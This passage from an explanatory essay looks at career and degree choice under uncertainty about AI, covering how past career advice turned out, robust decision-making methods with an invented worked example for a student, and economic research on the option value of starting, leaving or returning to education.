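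The warning has been premature so far. The United States had about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers in 2016 and just over 2 million in 2023, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys. Their median pay rose from about $41,000 to about $54,000, slightly faster than prices. Someone who became a driver in 2016 has had about ten years of wages. She may also have spent long weeks away from home, which was a better reason to avoid the job than the warning was.

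She also risked less by ignoring the forecast than a medical student did. Truck drivers train for weeks or months, so she could start earning soon and would lose little training time if the work disappeared. The warning may still prove right for people who expect to drive for 40 years, but it was irrelevant to someone who wanted a job for five.

Autor, Levy and Murnane were explaining how work had changed, but many people took their research as advice to get a degree and do non-routine work. A student who followed that advice in 2003 graduated around 2007, just before a severe recession, but over the longer run she has probably still earned more than people who stopped at high school. Kelly Education's *A new batch of college graduates faces an increasingly shaky job market*, a staffing firm's news digest, reports that the pay gap between the two groups has barely changed since 2000. Many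 who followed the advice had expected the gap to keep growing. The gap also overstates the effect of the degree itself, because people who go to university differ in other ways from those who don't.

One explanation for the flat premium resembles a slow version of the cobweb. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz describe a race between education and technology. As the Institute for New Economic Thinking summarises it, graduates' relative pay rises when technology moves ahead and falls when education catches up. Advising everyone to get a degree helps education catch up, which pushes graduates' relative pay down.

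A degree has also not guaranteed the kind of work that the rule promised. In early 2026, the New York Fed classed 41.5 per cent of recent American graduates as underemployed, meaning that their jobs typically don't require a degree. The reasoning behind the non-routine half of the rule has weakened too. It depended on programmers having to write explicit instructions, but language models learn from examples. They can now write software and essays, which a careers teacher in 2010 would have given as examples of safe, non-routine work.

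### Go into health care

"Go into health care" has a better record than the other four, largely because an ageing population needed more care, as advisers expected. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that more Americans gained health insurance under the 2010 Affordable Care Act. The advice also stayed good for longer than "learn to code". Nursing has the lowest underemployment of the subjects that the New York Fed tracks, at 12.8 per cent, according to JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year*. Shortages also extend to jobs that require fewer qualifications. The San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, according to the headline of a commentary by Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

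These measures leave out a lot. A nurse who hates her job isn't underemployed by the New York Fed's definition, and one who qualified in 2019 faced a pandemic within a year. "Health care" also covers everyone from nursing aides to surgeons, whose pay is very different, and the advice didn't specify which of these jobs a student should train for.

Limits on entry may also have protected people who followed the advice from competing with one another. American hospitals can train only as many radiologists as they have funded posts for, so a surge of interest leads to more rejected applicants rather than a glut of radiologists. In South Korea, ITIF argues, quotas on medical places keep doctors' returns high and draw the best students away from engineering. Computing has no such limit, and universities could more than double their intake in a decade. Entry limits benefit students who get a place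 but hurt applicants who don't and patients who wait longer.

Nursing is easier to enter than medicine, and enrolment in health subjects is now rising while enrolment in computing falls. If that continues for several years, today's students could face more competition for nursing jobs when they graduate, although current shortages would absorb some of the new nurses. The success of the advice is also little evidence of whether AI can do the work.

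| Advice | How it turned out | Did the reason hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training radiologists (2016) | Wrong so far; those who avoided it missed rising pay and a shortage | Partly: AI reads many scans well, but demand grew |
| Learn to code (about 2012–20) | Good for the class of 2015, a hard start for many in the class of 2025 | Until about 2022 |
| Avoid truck driving (mid-2010s) | Premature; jobs and pay grew to 2023 | Not yet |
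| Get a degree and do non-routine work (after 2003) | Right on average, but the premium stayed flat and many graduates are underemployed | For about 20 years; weaker since language models |
| Go into health care | Right for finding work; pay varies widely | Yes for demand; mostly untested for AI |

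## Choosing an option that holds up across several futures

A robust option does acceptably in many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. To find one, planners can use robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed around the turn of the millennium. They start with a few options, test each one in many possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. People who gave advice such as "learn to code" or "stop training radiologists" started instead with one forecast and worked out what to do if it came true.

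### How robust decision making works

Water planning provides some of the clearest examples. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe RAND's work for a water wholesaler in Southern California, which had written a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. The work followed four steps:

1. **Propose.** The people making the decision set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. The agency began with its existing plan, which relied on using far more groundwater and recycled water.
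2. **Run.** Analysts use a computer model to estimate how each option performs in many futures. RAND tried the plan in 200, which differed in climate, the agency's success in carrying out the plan, and economic conditions.
3. **Find the failures.** Analysts look for what the bad futures have in common. The plan cost at least 20 per cent more than expected in about 120 of the 200, which the agency counted as failure. The main cause was a combination of three things: much less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger climate effect on imported water than expected.
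4. **Revise and run again.** Planners change the option to deal with its weak points, often by adding signposts and triggers.

A signpost is an indicator watched over time, and a trigger is the level at which a planned change of course begins. In the revised plan, the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set threshold. This reduced the number of failures from about 120 to about 30 with the same early investments. More recycling and more storage of water from wet years cut it further to 25. Most of the improvement therefore came from being ready to change the plan. However, the simulated agency always acted when it reached a trigger, and real agencies and students may not.

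The trigger's sensitivity also matters. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of the Colorado River that used 23,508 futures. Its signposts were the levels of two large reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years. In one simulated future, a more sensitive trigger started new water projects sooner and kept a reservoir above its minimum level. In a wetter future, the same trigger might have led to spending on water that nobody needed.

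Planners who make a prediction and then act on it can miss the assumption that determines the result. In 2007 the US Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies predicted that renewal would cost taxpayers money because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption along with 16 others and found that renewal would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

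For the student with four offers, the equivalent assumption might be that employers will still hire beginners to write software. She and her parents could agree that the computing degree depends on this even if they disagree about the future of AI. Lempert and colleagues think that arguing over forecasts often leads to deadlock, and that settling on one leads to overconfidence.

### A worked example

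The student has no computer model, but she can use the same reasoning with a small table. The figures below are invented. They show the lifetime value of each option in thousands of dollars, meaning the present value of pay minus the costs of training. She considers three futures:

- **Slow change:** AI spreads gradually and employers still hire beginners.
- **Office work disrupted:** software takes over much of the work people do at a computer, while physical work continues much as before.
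- **Robots too:** machines also take over much of the physical work.

| Option | Slow change | Office work disrupted | Robots too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing degree | 1,000 | 450 | 300 |
| Nursing | 800 | 780 | 450 |
| Electrician | 700 | 720 | 350 |
| Broad quantitative degree | 900 | 650 | 380 |

If she acted on a prediction of slow change, she would choose computing. To see how much worse off she would be if the prediction were wrong, she can calculate each option's regret, which is how much less it yields in a given future than the best available option. For example, if AI disrupts office work, computing yields 450 and nursing yields 780, so the regret of choosing computing is 330.

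| Option | Regret: slow change | Regret: office work disrupted | Regret: robots too | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing degree | 0 | 330 | 150 | 330 |
| Nursing | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Electrician | 300 | 60 | 100 | 300 |
| Broad quantitative degree | 100 | 130 | 70 | 130 |

The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If u(i, j) is the value of option i in future j, and u*(j) is the best value that any option achieves in that future, the rule chooses the i that minimises:

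max over j of [u*(j) − u(i, j)]

In this table it picks the broad degree. But a worst-case rule, which compares only the lowest value in each row, picks nursing, whose lowest value is 450. Nursing also has the highest average if she gives the three futures equal weight, at 677 against 643 for the broad degree, 590 for the electrician and 583 for computing.

Nursing beats the apprenticeship in all three futures, so none of these rules could lead her to choose the apprenticeship. She might still prefer it for reasons the table leaves out, such as disliking hospitals, and real figures could change the order.

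She can also ask how likely slow change would have to be for each option to come out ahead. Let p be its probability, and suppose that the other two futures are equally likely. The expected values are then:

- Computing: 375 + 625p
- Nursing: 615 + 185p
- Electrician: 535 + 165p
- Broad degree: 515 + 385p

Nursing leads when p is below 0.50, the broad degree from 0.50 to about 0.58, and computing above that. Although the broad degree leads by at most about $9,000, it is never more than $100,000 behind the leader.

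The range also depends on what happens after offices are disrupted. If robots never follow, the broad degree leads when the probability of slow change is between about 0.57 and 0.67. If they always do, it leads only between 0.41 and 0.44. She can use these results without knowing the exact probability. If she puts the chance of slow change at one in four, nursing leads in every version, and if she puts it at four in five, computing does.

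The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave slow AI progress a 39 per cent chance. If she used that figure for p, it would favour nursing in most versions. But the chance of slow change in the job market could be higher, because the survey's scenarios leave out how quickly employers adopt AI.

### When a rejected option changes the choice

Suppose the university withdraws the computing offer. The student was going to turn it down anyway, so this shouldn't affect her decision. But the best available value under slow change falls from 1,000 to 900, which reduces nursing's largest regret from 200 to 100. The broad degree's largest regret is still 130, so nursing is now the minimax regret choice.

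This flaw in the rule is well known. Decision theorists say the rule violates Chernoff's condition, under which an option chosen from a long list should still be chosen from a shorter list that includes it. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington problem set, has students construct their own example.

The rule would also switch to nursing if the computing offer remained open but was worth 920 under slow change, instead of the 1,000 she estimated. An error of about 8 per cent in the value of an option she doesn't want is enough to change which of the others she takes.

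One argument for comparing options by regret is that people don't want to look foolish later for passing up something better. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, quote this argument from RAND's researchers but think it matters more that a choice shouldn't depend on irrelevant options. A student who would spend years thinking about the computing job she turned down may disagree. Either way, she can repeat the calculation, leaving out each rejected option in turn. If the answer changes, the remaining options are probably close enough for her to decide on other grounds.

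### Setting a minimum

Another approach is satisficing, which means setting a minimum and choosing the option that meets it in as many futures as possible. Suppose she needs a lifetime value of at least 400 to repay her loans and support herself. Nursing meets that minimum in all three futures, while the other options meet it in only two.

The result depends heavily on the minimum. At 600, nursing, the apprenticeship and the broad degree tie, each passing in two futures. At 850, only computing and the broad degree pass, and only under slow change. She should base the minimum on her needs and write it down before she looks at the table. Otherwise, she may choose a minimum that favours the option she already likes.

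With a fixed minimum, removing the computing offer doesn't change the other options' scores. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed minimum for this reason, and compare it to approval voting, where people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. If the rule instead picks the option with the most first places, similar options can split the vote, as similar candidates can in an ordinary election. Nursing comes first in two futures and computing in one, but if she listed two nursing courses and each came first in one future, each would only tie with computing.

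RAND's researchers usually set a limit on regret instead of a minimum value. If she accepts a regret of up to 150, the broad degree passes in all three futures, and each of the others passes in only two. But this brings back the problem with rejected options, because the regrets depend on which other options are on the list.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, apply a similar idea to a 17-year-old choosing a college. They suggest asking how wrong her estimates of a college could be before it stopped being good enough. The usual advice is to score each college on everything that matters to her, weight the scores and add them up. In their example, she wants to study field biology, and Brown has three relevant biologists while Swarthmore has one. If one left, she would still have two to study with at Brown but none at Swarthmore. Brown also has good programmes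 in music and molecular biology in case her interests change.

Unlike the worst-case rule, this approach doesn't require her to imagine the worst thing that could happen, which she may be unable to do. It covers changes in the student as well as in the labour market. If she is unsure what kind of work she likes, the broad degree may hold up better than it does in the table.

### Probabilities and the cost of caution

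Bayesian decision theorists would object, as before, that she might as well guess the probabilities and calculate. Mogensen and Thorstad cite the philosopher John Broome, who recommends doing this for climate policy because expected value theory is so well founded. Schwartz and colleagues reply that a 17-year-old could put a number on how likely she is to love biology at Swarthmore, but it might not mean anything. In their view, she can see that Brown would hold up under more departures without estimating how likely any of them are.

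That reply works for comparing two biology departments, but less well for counting futures. Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that rules which prefer success in "more" futures implicitly rely on probabilities. The student's table has this problem, because her ranking can change with how she divides up the same set of possibilities. If she splits slow change into two versions with the same values and gives all four futures equal weight, nursing and the broad degree tie. If she splits it into three, computing wins.

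It therefore seems better to use the table to find which probabilities would change her mind than to use it to avoid estimating them. Both sides can accept the calculated switching points of 0.50 and 0.58, but they disagree about what she should do if she can't say where her probability falls relative to them.

Caution can also be expensive. If slow change has a probability of 0.8 and the other two futures are equally likely, the expected value is $875,000 for computing, $823,000 for the broad degree and $763,000 for nursing. Choosing the broad degree instead of computing would cost her $52,000 on average, and choosing nursing would cost her $112,000. Students who avoided radiology probably lost money in the same way.

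The case for caution depends partly on how much a bad outcome would hurt. A student with debts and no family support may care more about avoiding 300 than about reaching 1,000. A Bayesian can allow for this without a special rule. If each doubling of lifetime value is worth the same to the student, she can compare the average logarithm of each option's values instead of the average value. Nursing then leads until the probability of slow change reaches about 0.60, the broad degree leads from there to about 0.74, and computing leads above that. Some of the appeal of robust options may therefore come from ordinary risk aversion, which doesn't require deep uncertainty.

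There is also little evidence that robust decision making leads to better results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is too new to have a track record on decisions whose effects take decades to appear.

### Futures missing from the list

All of these rules can go wrong if the list leaves out an important future. If the student forgot about office disruption and gave the other two futures equal weight, computing would score highest. She might also think only about AI and overlook a future in which the government cuts hospital budgets. Suppose that in this future computing is worth 950, nursing 500, the apprenticeship 680 and the broad degree 850. If all four futures had equal weight, the broad degree would overtake nursing.

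Health-care planners have made similar mistakes. Palmer (2022) writes in *Doing right when you are wrong* that demand for staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) depends mainly on funding and the cost of employing people, both of which are hard to predict. In 2018 there were fewer nurses caring for adults than even the worst case in national plans made three years earlier, so a worst-case rule wouldn't have protected anyone who relied on those plans.

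### Use in education and workforce planning

The closest example in education planning comes from English medical schools. *Robust workforce planning for the English medical workforce* (Willis, Woodward and Cave, 2013) describes a model of the supply of and demand for doctors up to 2040. Training a hospital consultant typically takes 15 years or more, so schools can't quickly correct a shortage or a surplus. The planners tested policies in four scenarios and preferred those that stayed closest to the ideal workforce across all of them. They recognised that four scenarios might be too few.

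Their work led to a 2 per cent cut in the medical school intake from 2013, along with a review every three years. The number of places fell from 6,195 to 6,071 that year, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. But in 2017 the government announced up to 1,500 extra places a year (*More undergraduate medical education places*, 2017). According to Britain's health department, DHSC (2024), the number had reached 7,500 by 2020, and the plan was to double it by 2031.

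The reversal doesn't prove that the cut was a mistake, because the government also wanted to train more of its doctors at home. If it was a mistake, the small size of the cut and the regular reviews limited the damage. However, Palmer argues that the NHS has long worried too much about training too many staff, when a shortage is worse from almost every point of view. A score that treated a shortage and a surplus of the same size as equally bad would not reflect this difference.

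Belgian planners later used the same framework for midwives. *Multi-Objective Robust Decision-Making Approach to a Joint Problem Under Deep Uncertainty* (Turan, Kahagalage and Elsawah, 2026) uses a version of RAND's method to plan recruitment and promotion in a hypothetical case based on the Australian navy's purchase of nuclear submarines. In this case, planners don't know how many sailors will leave or when the submarines will arrive. Turan and colleagues note that most workforce studies still base their plans on a prediction.

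These examples are about how many people an organisation should train or recruit. RAND names water, energy and coastal protection as areas where it uses the method, but not education. Studies that apply the method to one person's choice of degree or occupation are hard to find and may not exist. The college example from Schwartz and colleagues is a thought experiment and doesn't track how anyone's choice turned out.

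### A one-page version for one person

An individual also lacks the computer models that planners use. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, acknowledges that the cost of building them puts the method out of reach for many organisations too, and calls for a lighter version. The student can still ask the same questions on one sheet of paper:

1. **Options.** List every realistic option, including combinations such as a degree with a year of paid work.
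2. **Minimum.** Write down the income you need and anything about a job that you couldn't put up with.
3. **Futures.** Describe at least four. In one, AI should improve faster than you expect. Another should have nothing to do with AI, such as cuts in public spending or an injury that rules out physical work.
4. **Failures.** For each option, complete the sentence "This fails if…". Planners call these load-bearing assumptions, because the plan collapses if one of them is wrong.
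5. **Changes.** Look for a way to make each option fail less often, and write down what it costs.
6. **Choice.** Choose an option, and note what you would have to believe to choose a different one.
7. **Signposts.** Decide what to watch, what level would make you act, what you would do and when you will next check.

The fifth step may bring only a small improvement. The broad degree does badly if office employers stop taking beginners, so the student might add a placement year to get supervised experience. Suppose this costs her $20,000 in every future but increases her earnings by $80,000 if AI disrupts office work. The three values become 880, 710 and 360, and her largest regret falls from 130 to 120. She would now regret the choice most under slow change, where she wouldn't need the placement.

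If she chose the broad degree, her signposts might look like this:

| Signpost | Trigger | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of graduates from her own course in skilled work a year later | Below half, two years in a row | Apply for further training that leads to a licensed occupation, such as teaching or nursing |
| Her own applications for summer work that uses the degree | No offer by the end of her second year | Add a placement year or transfer to a course that includes one |
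| Local job adverts for newly qualified teachers and nurses | Down by a third in two years | Stop relying on these jobs as a fallback and redo the table |

These levels are only examples. She should set her own before she sees any results, because afterwards she may be tempted to explain bad ones away. She also needs to check that each planned change is possible. For example, a transfer that the university allows only in the first year is no use if the trigger comes at the end of the second.

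A good trigger shouldn't go off by chance. Suppose 40 people graduate from her course each year, and each has a 60 per cent chance of finding skilled work. In about 7 per cent of years, fewer than half will find it. If she waits for two bad years in a row, the chance of a false alarm in any pair of years falls to about half a per cent, but she will notice a real problem a year later. National figures can be unreliable too. The margin of error on unemployment among young computer engineering graduates is so wide that a trigger set at 9 per cent could easily go off when nothing had changed.

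Widely reported figures can also contribute to a cobweb cycle, because other students react to them. She learns less about the labour market from her own applications, but more about her own chances, and nobody else will change course because of them.

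## The value of being able to wait, stop or switch

A trigger is useful only if the student can still change course when she reaches it. Option value is the extra worth a choice has because she can stop, delay or change it once she knows more. The name comes from finance, where an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at an agreed price.

### A course with two stages

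Suppose a course has two stages that cost 40 each, in thousands of dollars. The qualification turns out to be worth either 140 or nothing, with equal chance. If she has to commit to both stages at the start, her expected gain is:

½ × 140 − 80 = −10

She should turn the course down. But suppose she finds out what the qualification is worth at the end of stage one, and is free to leave. She then pays the second 40 only if it leads to 140:

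−40 + ½ × (140 − 40) = +10

The course is now worth starting at the same price. Half the time she will leave with nothing and be 40 worse off, but starting will still have been a sensible decision. The option value is 10 rather than 20 because, without the right to leave, she would not have started the course and so would have gained nothing rather than lost 10.

The right to leave is worth something here only because the outcomes are so far apart. If the qualification were worth either 100 or 40, the average would still be 70, but she would have no reason to leave, because even in the bad case the second stage would bring in the 40 it cost. Her expected gain would be −10 with or without the right to leave.

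She should also ignore what she has already spent. If the qualification turned out to be worth 60, she would lose 20 on the whole course, but after stage one she should still finish it, because spending another 40 would bring in 60.

Most importantly, what she learns has to be reliable. Suppose the evidence at the end of stage one points the right way with probability q, and she continues only if it looks good. Her expected gain is:

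−40 + ½ × (140q − 40)

This is positive only if q is above about 0.86. If the evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, she would lose 4 on average.

### Waiting a year

She could also wait before starting. If a year's delay reveals the answer before she pays anything, and takes 15 off the good outcome, waiting is worth:

½ × (140 − 15 − 80) = 22.5

That is better than starting now. If the delay takes 40 off the good outcome, waiting and starting now are worth the same. If it takes 45 off, waiting is worth only 7.5 and she should start now. If she learns nothing during the year, waiting only lowers the value. Taking 15 off the good outcome reduces the value of the course she can leave after stage one from 10 to 2.5.

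A cheap trial may be better than both. If a summer job in the field cost her 5 in lost wages and revealed the answer, it would be worth 25. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes a similar choice for firms adopting AI, which can wait for better technology or pay for a small pilot. Economists call an option of this kind a real option, but the paper cautions that not every decision made in stages is one. The chooser needs a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a genuine decision to make when the time comes. A gap year often fails the last condition because the student has the same place waiting and never seriously reconsiders it.

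### What the right to leave college is worth

Many people who drop out of college were right to try it, according to Stange in *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, because they could not know when they enrolled how it would go. Among American men who graduate from high school, 28 per cent start college and leave before finishing a fourth year. The standard model of education as an investment makes this look like a mistake. Men's lifetime earnings minus tuition hardly rise with time spent in college until the fourth year, when they jump, so few would stop halfway if they knew in advance how college would go.

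Stange estimated the value of being able to try college before committing to it, using the records of 2,055 American men who finished high school in 1992, including their college transcripts. The records didn't include adult incomes, so he predicted them from the incomes of men about 12 years older with similar backgrounds. In his model, students learn from their grades how hard they find college, and each year they also get new information about their circumstances and job prospects. He simulated their choices twice, first with students free to leave after any year and then with everyone having to commit before enrolling.

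The freedom to leave college before graduating was worth an average of $14,900 in 1992 prices, or 14 per cent of the total value of the chance to attend. It was worth up to $25,000 to students of middling expected ability, who were the least sure whether college suited them, and only about $300 to those with the weakest prospects, who would rarely have enrolled anyway. About 60 per cent of the value came from what students learned in their first year. The freedom to leave lowered the graduation rate among the strongest students but made them better off, because some who would have committed to a degree even without that freedom found that they didn't want to finish it.

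The 14 per cent is fairly stable, ranging from 12 to 19 per cent in other versions of the model, but the dollar figure reaches $44,600 in the least restricted one. The model also assumes that people who leave college can't return and that they learn nothing about themselves at work. Stange thinks this probably overstates how much option value should affect the decision to enrol, since a job can also teach someone what they are good at. But the estimate leaves out the freedom to change subject or college, which may matter more to a student who is sure she wants a degree but unsure which one.

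Students seem to underrate the option to drop out of college. *Perceived and actual option values of college enrollment* (Gong, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner, 2020) uses surveys from Berea College in Kentucky to compare the option's actual value with the value implied by students' own expectations. It reports that the average perceived value was 65 per cent smaller than the actual one.

Graduates can also limit their losses by taking a job that doesn't require a degree. Lee, Shin and Lee, in *The Option Value of Human Capital*, argue that this fallback and the option to drop out both make very low pay less likely for people who go to college. Simply comparing average pay and its spread therefore makes college look riskier than it is. Even with these options, college isn't a good choice for everyone. Lee and colleagues find that subsidies to draw in students who would otherwise narrowly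 decide against college would bring almost no net benefit, because those students are far more likely to drop out or end up in jobs that don't need their degree.

### Going on and coming back

Bhuller, Eisenhauer and Mendel (2022), in *Sequential Choices, Option Values, and the Returns to Education*, use "option value" more broadly, for the whole value of being allowed to continue to further schooling, even if the student learns nothing new along the way. Suppose the qualification in the two-stage course were certain to be worth 140. Stange's measure would give an option value of zero, because the student would have nothing to learn. Theirs would give 100, because stage one is worth 60 if she can go on to stage two and −40 if she can't. Their percentages therefore can't be compared with Stange's 14 per cent.

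The estimates come from a model fitted to Norwegian register data on 9,156 men born between 1955 and 1960. Each year from age 15 to 50, the men could study on an academic or vocational track, work in one of three sectors or stay at home. The option to continue in school made up at most 11 per cent of the value of a year of school. That share peaked in the 11th year, just before the academic high school diploma, and was close to zero after the 15th.

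Even a small share of the value can decide a choice. Of the high-ability men who reached that 11th year, 94 per cent would not have taken it without the right to continue their schooling. In the 12th year, which brought the diploma, 82 per cent would have studied even without that right. The model's predictions were also reasonably accurate on data that hadn't been used to build it. When Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, the share of men finishing high school rose by about 2 percentage points, and the model had predicted 3.

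The Norwegian men could return to school after leaving, but Bhuller and colleagues estimate that the cost of returning was very high. Hardly anyone was enrolled after age 33. Of the men who left after the eighth year in their simulations, about 85 per cent of those with high ability eventually completed at least middle school, compared with about 10 per cent of those with low ability.

Late study is more common in the United States. *Better late than never* (Yang, 2025) uses a survey that has followed Americans born between 1957 and 1964 since 1979. About two-thirds of those with a bachelor's degree had started late or taken a break, and more than 10 per cent finished after age 35. People from poorer families were more likely to finish late. About 35 per cent of everyone in the survey had been to college without getting a bachelor's degree.

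Yang then built a model in which people can enrol in any year of their working lives, and compared it with a version in which they can start only at 18 and never return after leaving. Removing the flexibility reduced average welfare by the equivalent of nearly 4 per cent of consumption, which was a quarter of the total value of college in the model. Flexible access was worth twice as much to the people with the least wealth at 18 as to those with the most.

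The reason for going to college also changed with age. College's value as an investment peaked at 19 and had disappeared by 24. From about 22, college worked more like insurance, because people whose careers had gone badly could go back to study. This benefit was largest at around 24. Being able to enrol after 29 added only a little value.

This is encouraging for a student who fears her first choice will go wrong, but in the model, when one worker's skills lose value, other people's skills keep theirs, and college still teaches something employers want. If AI made a whole occupation less valuable, many people would need to retrain at once, and some of the courses they might take would have lost value too.

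### Does uncertainty delay study or prolong it?

Economic models differ on whether greater uncertainty should make someone more willing to study. Jacobs finds that it should make her slower to start. In his model, a school-leaver can enrol now or work for a year first, and by the end of that year she knows whether the return to a degree has gone up or down. She can't undo enrolling, so she should enrol now only if the expected return exceeds an ordinary profit by enough to make up for losing the chance to wait.

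If the possible rise and fall in the return cancel out on average, his formula implies that the return needed to justify enrolling immediately is higher than in the standard model by a factor of:

(1 + r − q)/(r + (1 − q)(1 − δ))

Here r is the interest rate, q is the chance that the return rises, and δ is how far it falls otherwise. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and even odds, a possible fall of 20 per cent means she needs a return 22 per cent higher. A possible fall of 40 per cent raises this to 57 per cent. The size of the possible rise doesn't appear in the formula. Economists call this the "bad news principle". Waiting helps only by letting her avoid a bad outcome, since she could have had the good one by enrolling straight away.

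Hogan and Walker (2005), in *Education Choice under Uncertainty*, reach almost the opposite conclusion, because in their model the student is already in school and the step she can't undo is leaving. While she studies, the wage she could earn drifts upwards, with random rises and falls. If it rises far enough, she leaves and takes the job. If it falls, she stays and waits for it to recover. More uncertainty makes a very good offer more likely without making a bad one more harmful, so she holds out for higher pay and usually studies for longer, even if she is indifferent to risk.

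The size of the effect depends on how much risk there is. In the simplest version of their model, a person who is indifferent to risk leaves when her potential wage reaches:

Y* = φθ/(θ − 1)

φ is the yearly value she places on being in school, and θ is a number that falls as risk increases. With their own figures for the average return to a year of schooling (7 per cent), the discount rate (10 per cent) and risk (2 per cent), Y* is only about 0.3 per cent higher than it would be under certainty. If the risk were 20 per cent, it would be 26 per cent higher.

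Stange's model supports a third answer, that uncertainty should make people more willing to start college, because they can only find out whether it suits them by going. The models disagree because they make different assumptions about when the student gets new information and which step is hard to undo.

| Model | Where she learns the answer | Hard to undo | Effect of more uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
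| Jacobs | Outside college, while waiting | Enrolling | Starts later |
| Stange | In college | Leaving, though she can leave after any year | More likely to start |
| Hogan and Walker | In school, as her potential wage changes | Leaving | Stays longer |

Tuition and lost wages cannot be recovered, as Jacobs assumes, but leaving education is less final than it is in the other two models. Among the men in Stange's data, between 16 and 29 per cent of those who left education returned within a year, depending on when they left, though few of those who returned earned a bachelor's degree. Hogan and Walker reply that their result still holds in a weaker form as long as going back costs something.

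Jacobs's more damaging objection is that their result requires students to enjoy school. If φ were zero or negative, everyone in the model would leave at once. He doubts that enjoyment outweighs effort for most students, given how many drop out and how high the returns to a degree must be to attract people.

A weakness in his own model matters more for this decision. He acknowledges that a year is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about the labour market, and suggests that the model is better suited to uncertainty about ability. But a year of work in a shop or café may not show her whether she can cope with university mathematics. If she is unsure about her ability, Stange's assumption seems closer to the truth, and she has a reason to start college. If she is unsure about AI, she may learn about as much outside college as in it, but probably not enough in a year to justify waiting.

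### What she can learn in time

Most of the estimates above measure what people learn about themselves, such as their grades, tastes and luck at work. They are much less useful for judging the value of waiting to see what a technology does. *Relaxing the Rational Expectations Assumption*, a thesis based on the Berea surveys, finds that students were very unsure about their future income when they arrived and that most of that uncertainty remained when they finished. Much of the drop in uncertainty came from learning their final grades and major.

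This weakens part of Lee and colleagues' case, in which students can quit after learning what they would earn as graduates. If students learn most of this only after graduating, the right to quit protects them mainly from a course that doesn't suit them. They can still take a job that doesn't need a degree after graduating, but by then they have paid for the whole degree.

In the invented figures for the student's four offers, it hardly matters which course she starts with if she learns early which future she is in and loses little by switching. Suppose she starts the computing degree and can move to nursing after a year, which would take 60 off her result. If she knows by then which future she is in, she ends up with 1,000 under slow change, 720 if AI disrupts office work and 390 if robots take over physical work too. Her largest regret is 60, compared with 130 for the broad quantitative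 degree, which had the smallest largest regret when she couldn't switch. Her largest regret is also 60 if she starts with nursing and can move to computing on the same terms.

If she finds out only after graduating, when retraining costs 200, her largest regret is 200 whether she started with computing or nursing. The broad degree is then better by this measure, even if she never switches from it.

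For AI, the second case seems more realistic. If she starts in autumn 2026, she will know by the end of her first year in 2027 whether she likes programming, and perhaps whether students two years ahead of her are finding placements. That is useful, but weak evidence about pay in 2040. Economists disagree mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and better models alone won't settle that. The two-stage course was worth starting only if the evidence was right at least about 86 per cent of the time, and nothing she could observe about AI by 2027 is likely to be that reliable.

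### The price of keeping options open

People who advise students to keep their options open often ignore the cost. A student who takes a gap year usually loses about one year of the earnings premium, because she starts skilled work a year later and retires at the same age. If the premium is $20,000 a year for 40 years, discounted at 4 per cent, losing the first year reduces its present value by about $19,000, or 5 per cent. That might be worth paying to avoid a course she would hate, but probably not to wait for economists to agree about AI.

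If she keeps delaying, she gives up more, including depth, because each term she spends sampling subjects leaves her less time to get better at one of them. A student who never specialises may graduate with several possible careers but no employer willing to train her for any of them.

Some options also expire while she is thinking. A university may let her defer her place for a year, but the local firm that offered the apprenticeship may hire someone else. Other choices rule out later options without much warning. In the Norwegian system of the 1960s, pupils who took the vocational track after seven years of school normally couldn't go on to an academic high school, which was the usual route to university. A 14-year-old who chose that track just to try practical work was giving up most of her chance of a degree.

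It therefore makes sense to make sacrifices for flexibility when she is unsure and will soon know more. If she has wanted to be a nurse for years and has worked in a care home, being able to switch is worth little to her, and she may do better to commit. If she is choosing computing mainly because it used to pay well, being able to leave early is worth much more.

### Where flexibility comes from

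She can look for a few practical features before she accepts an offer:

- **Credits that transfer.** In the two-stage course, the bad outcome happens half the time. If stage one then counted towards another course she wanted to take and saved her 40, that would be worth 20 to her before she started. But transfers can be harder than brochures suggest. When Stange allowed for it, moving from a two-year to a four-year American college had a substantial cost beyond the higher tuition and longer journey. She should ask which courses would accept her credits, and get the answer in writing.
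- **A late choice of major.** This lets her try a subject before committing to it, and the Berea evidence suggests that grades and major are what students learn most about. It helps less if the subjects she is choosing between would all suffer in the same future, as computing and data science might.
- **A useful first credential.** If stage one ended with a certificate worth 20 to someone who left, the value of the two-stage course would double from 10 to 20. American community colleges offer something similar, with two cheap years that can lead to a job or to a longer degree. The Norwegian results also suggest checking where the diplomas fall, because leaving a few months before one can waste most of what the earlier years were for.
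- **Low debt.** Borrowing doesn't change the sums in the example, but it can stop her acting on them. If she leaves after stage one owing 40, the repayments may make a second course unaffordable, and she may stay on a bad course because she can't pay for a better one. This is probably one reason to prefer a cheaper first year, even at a less well-known college.
- **A trial before enrolling.** A week shadowing a nurse or a summer with an electrician costs little and doesn't use up a year. It won't show her what AI will do to either job, but it may show her that she doesn't want one of them.

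## Broad education or training for one occupation

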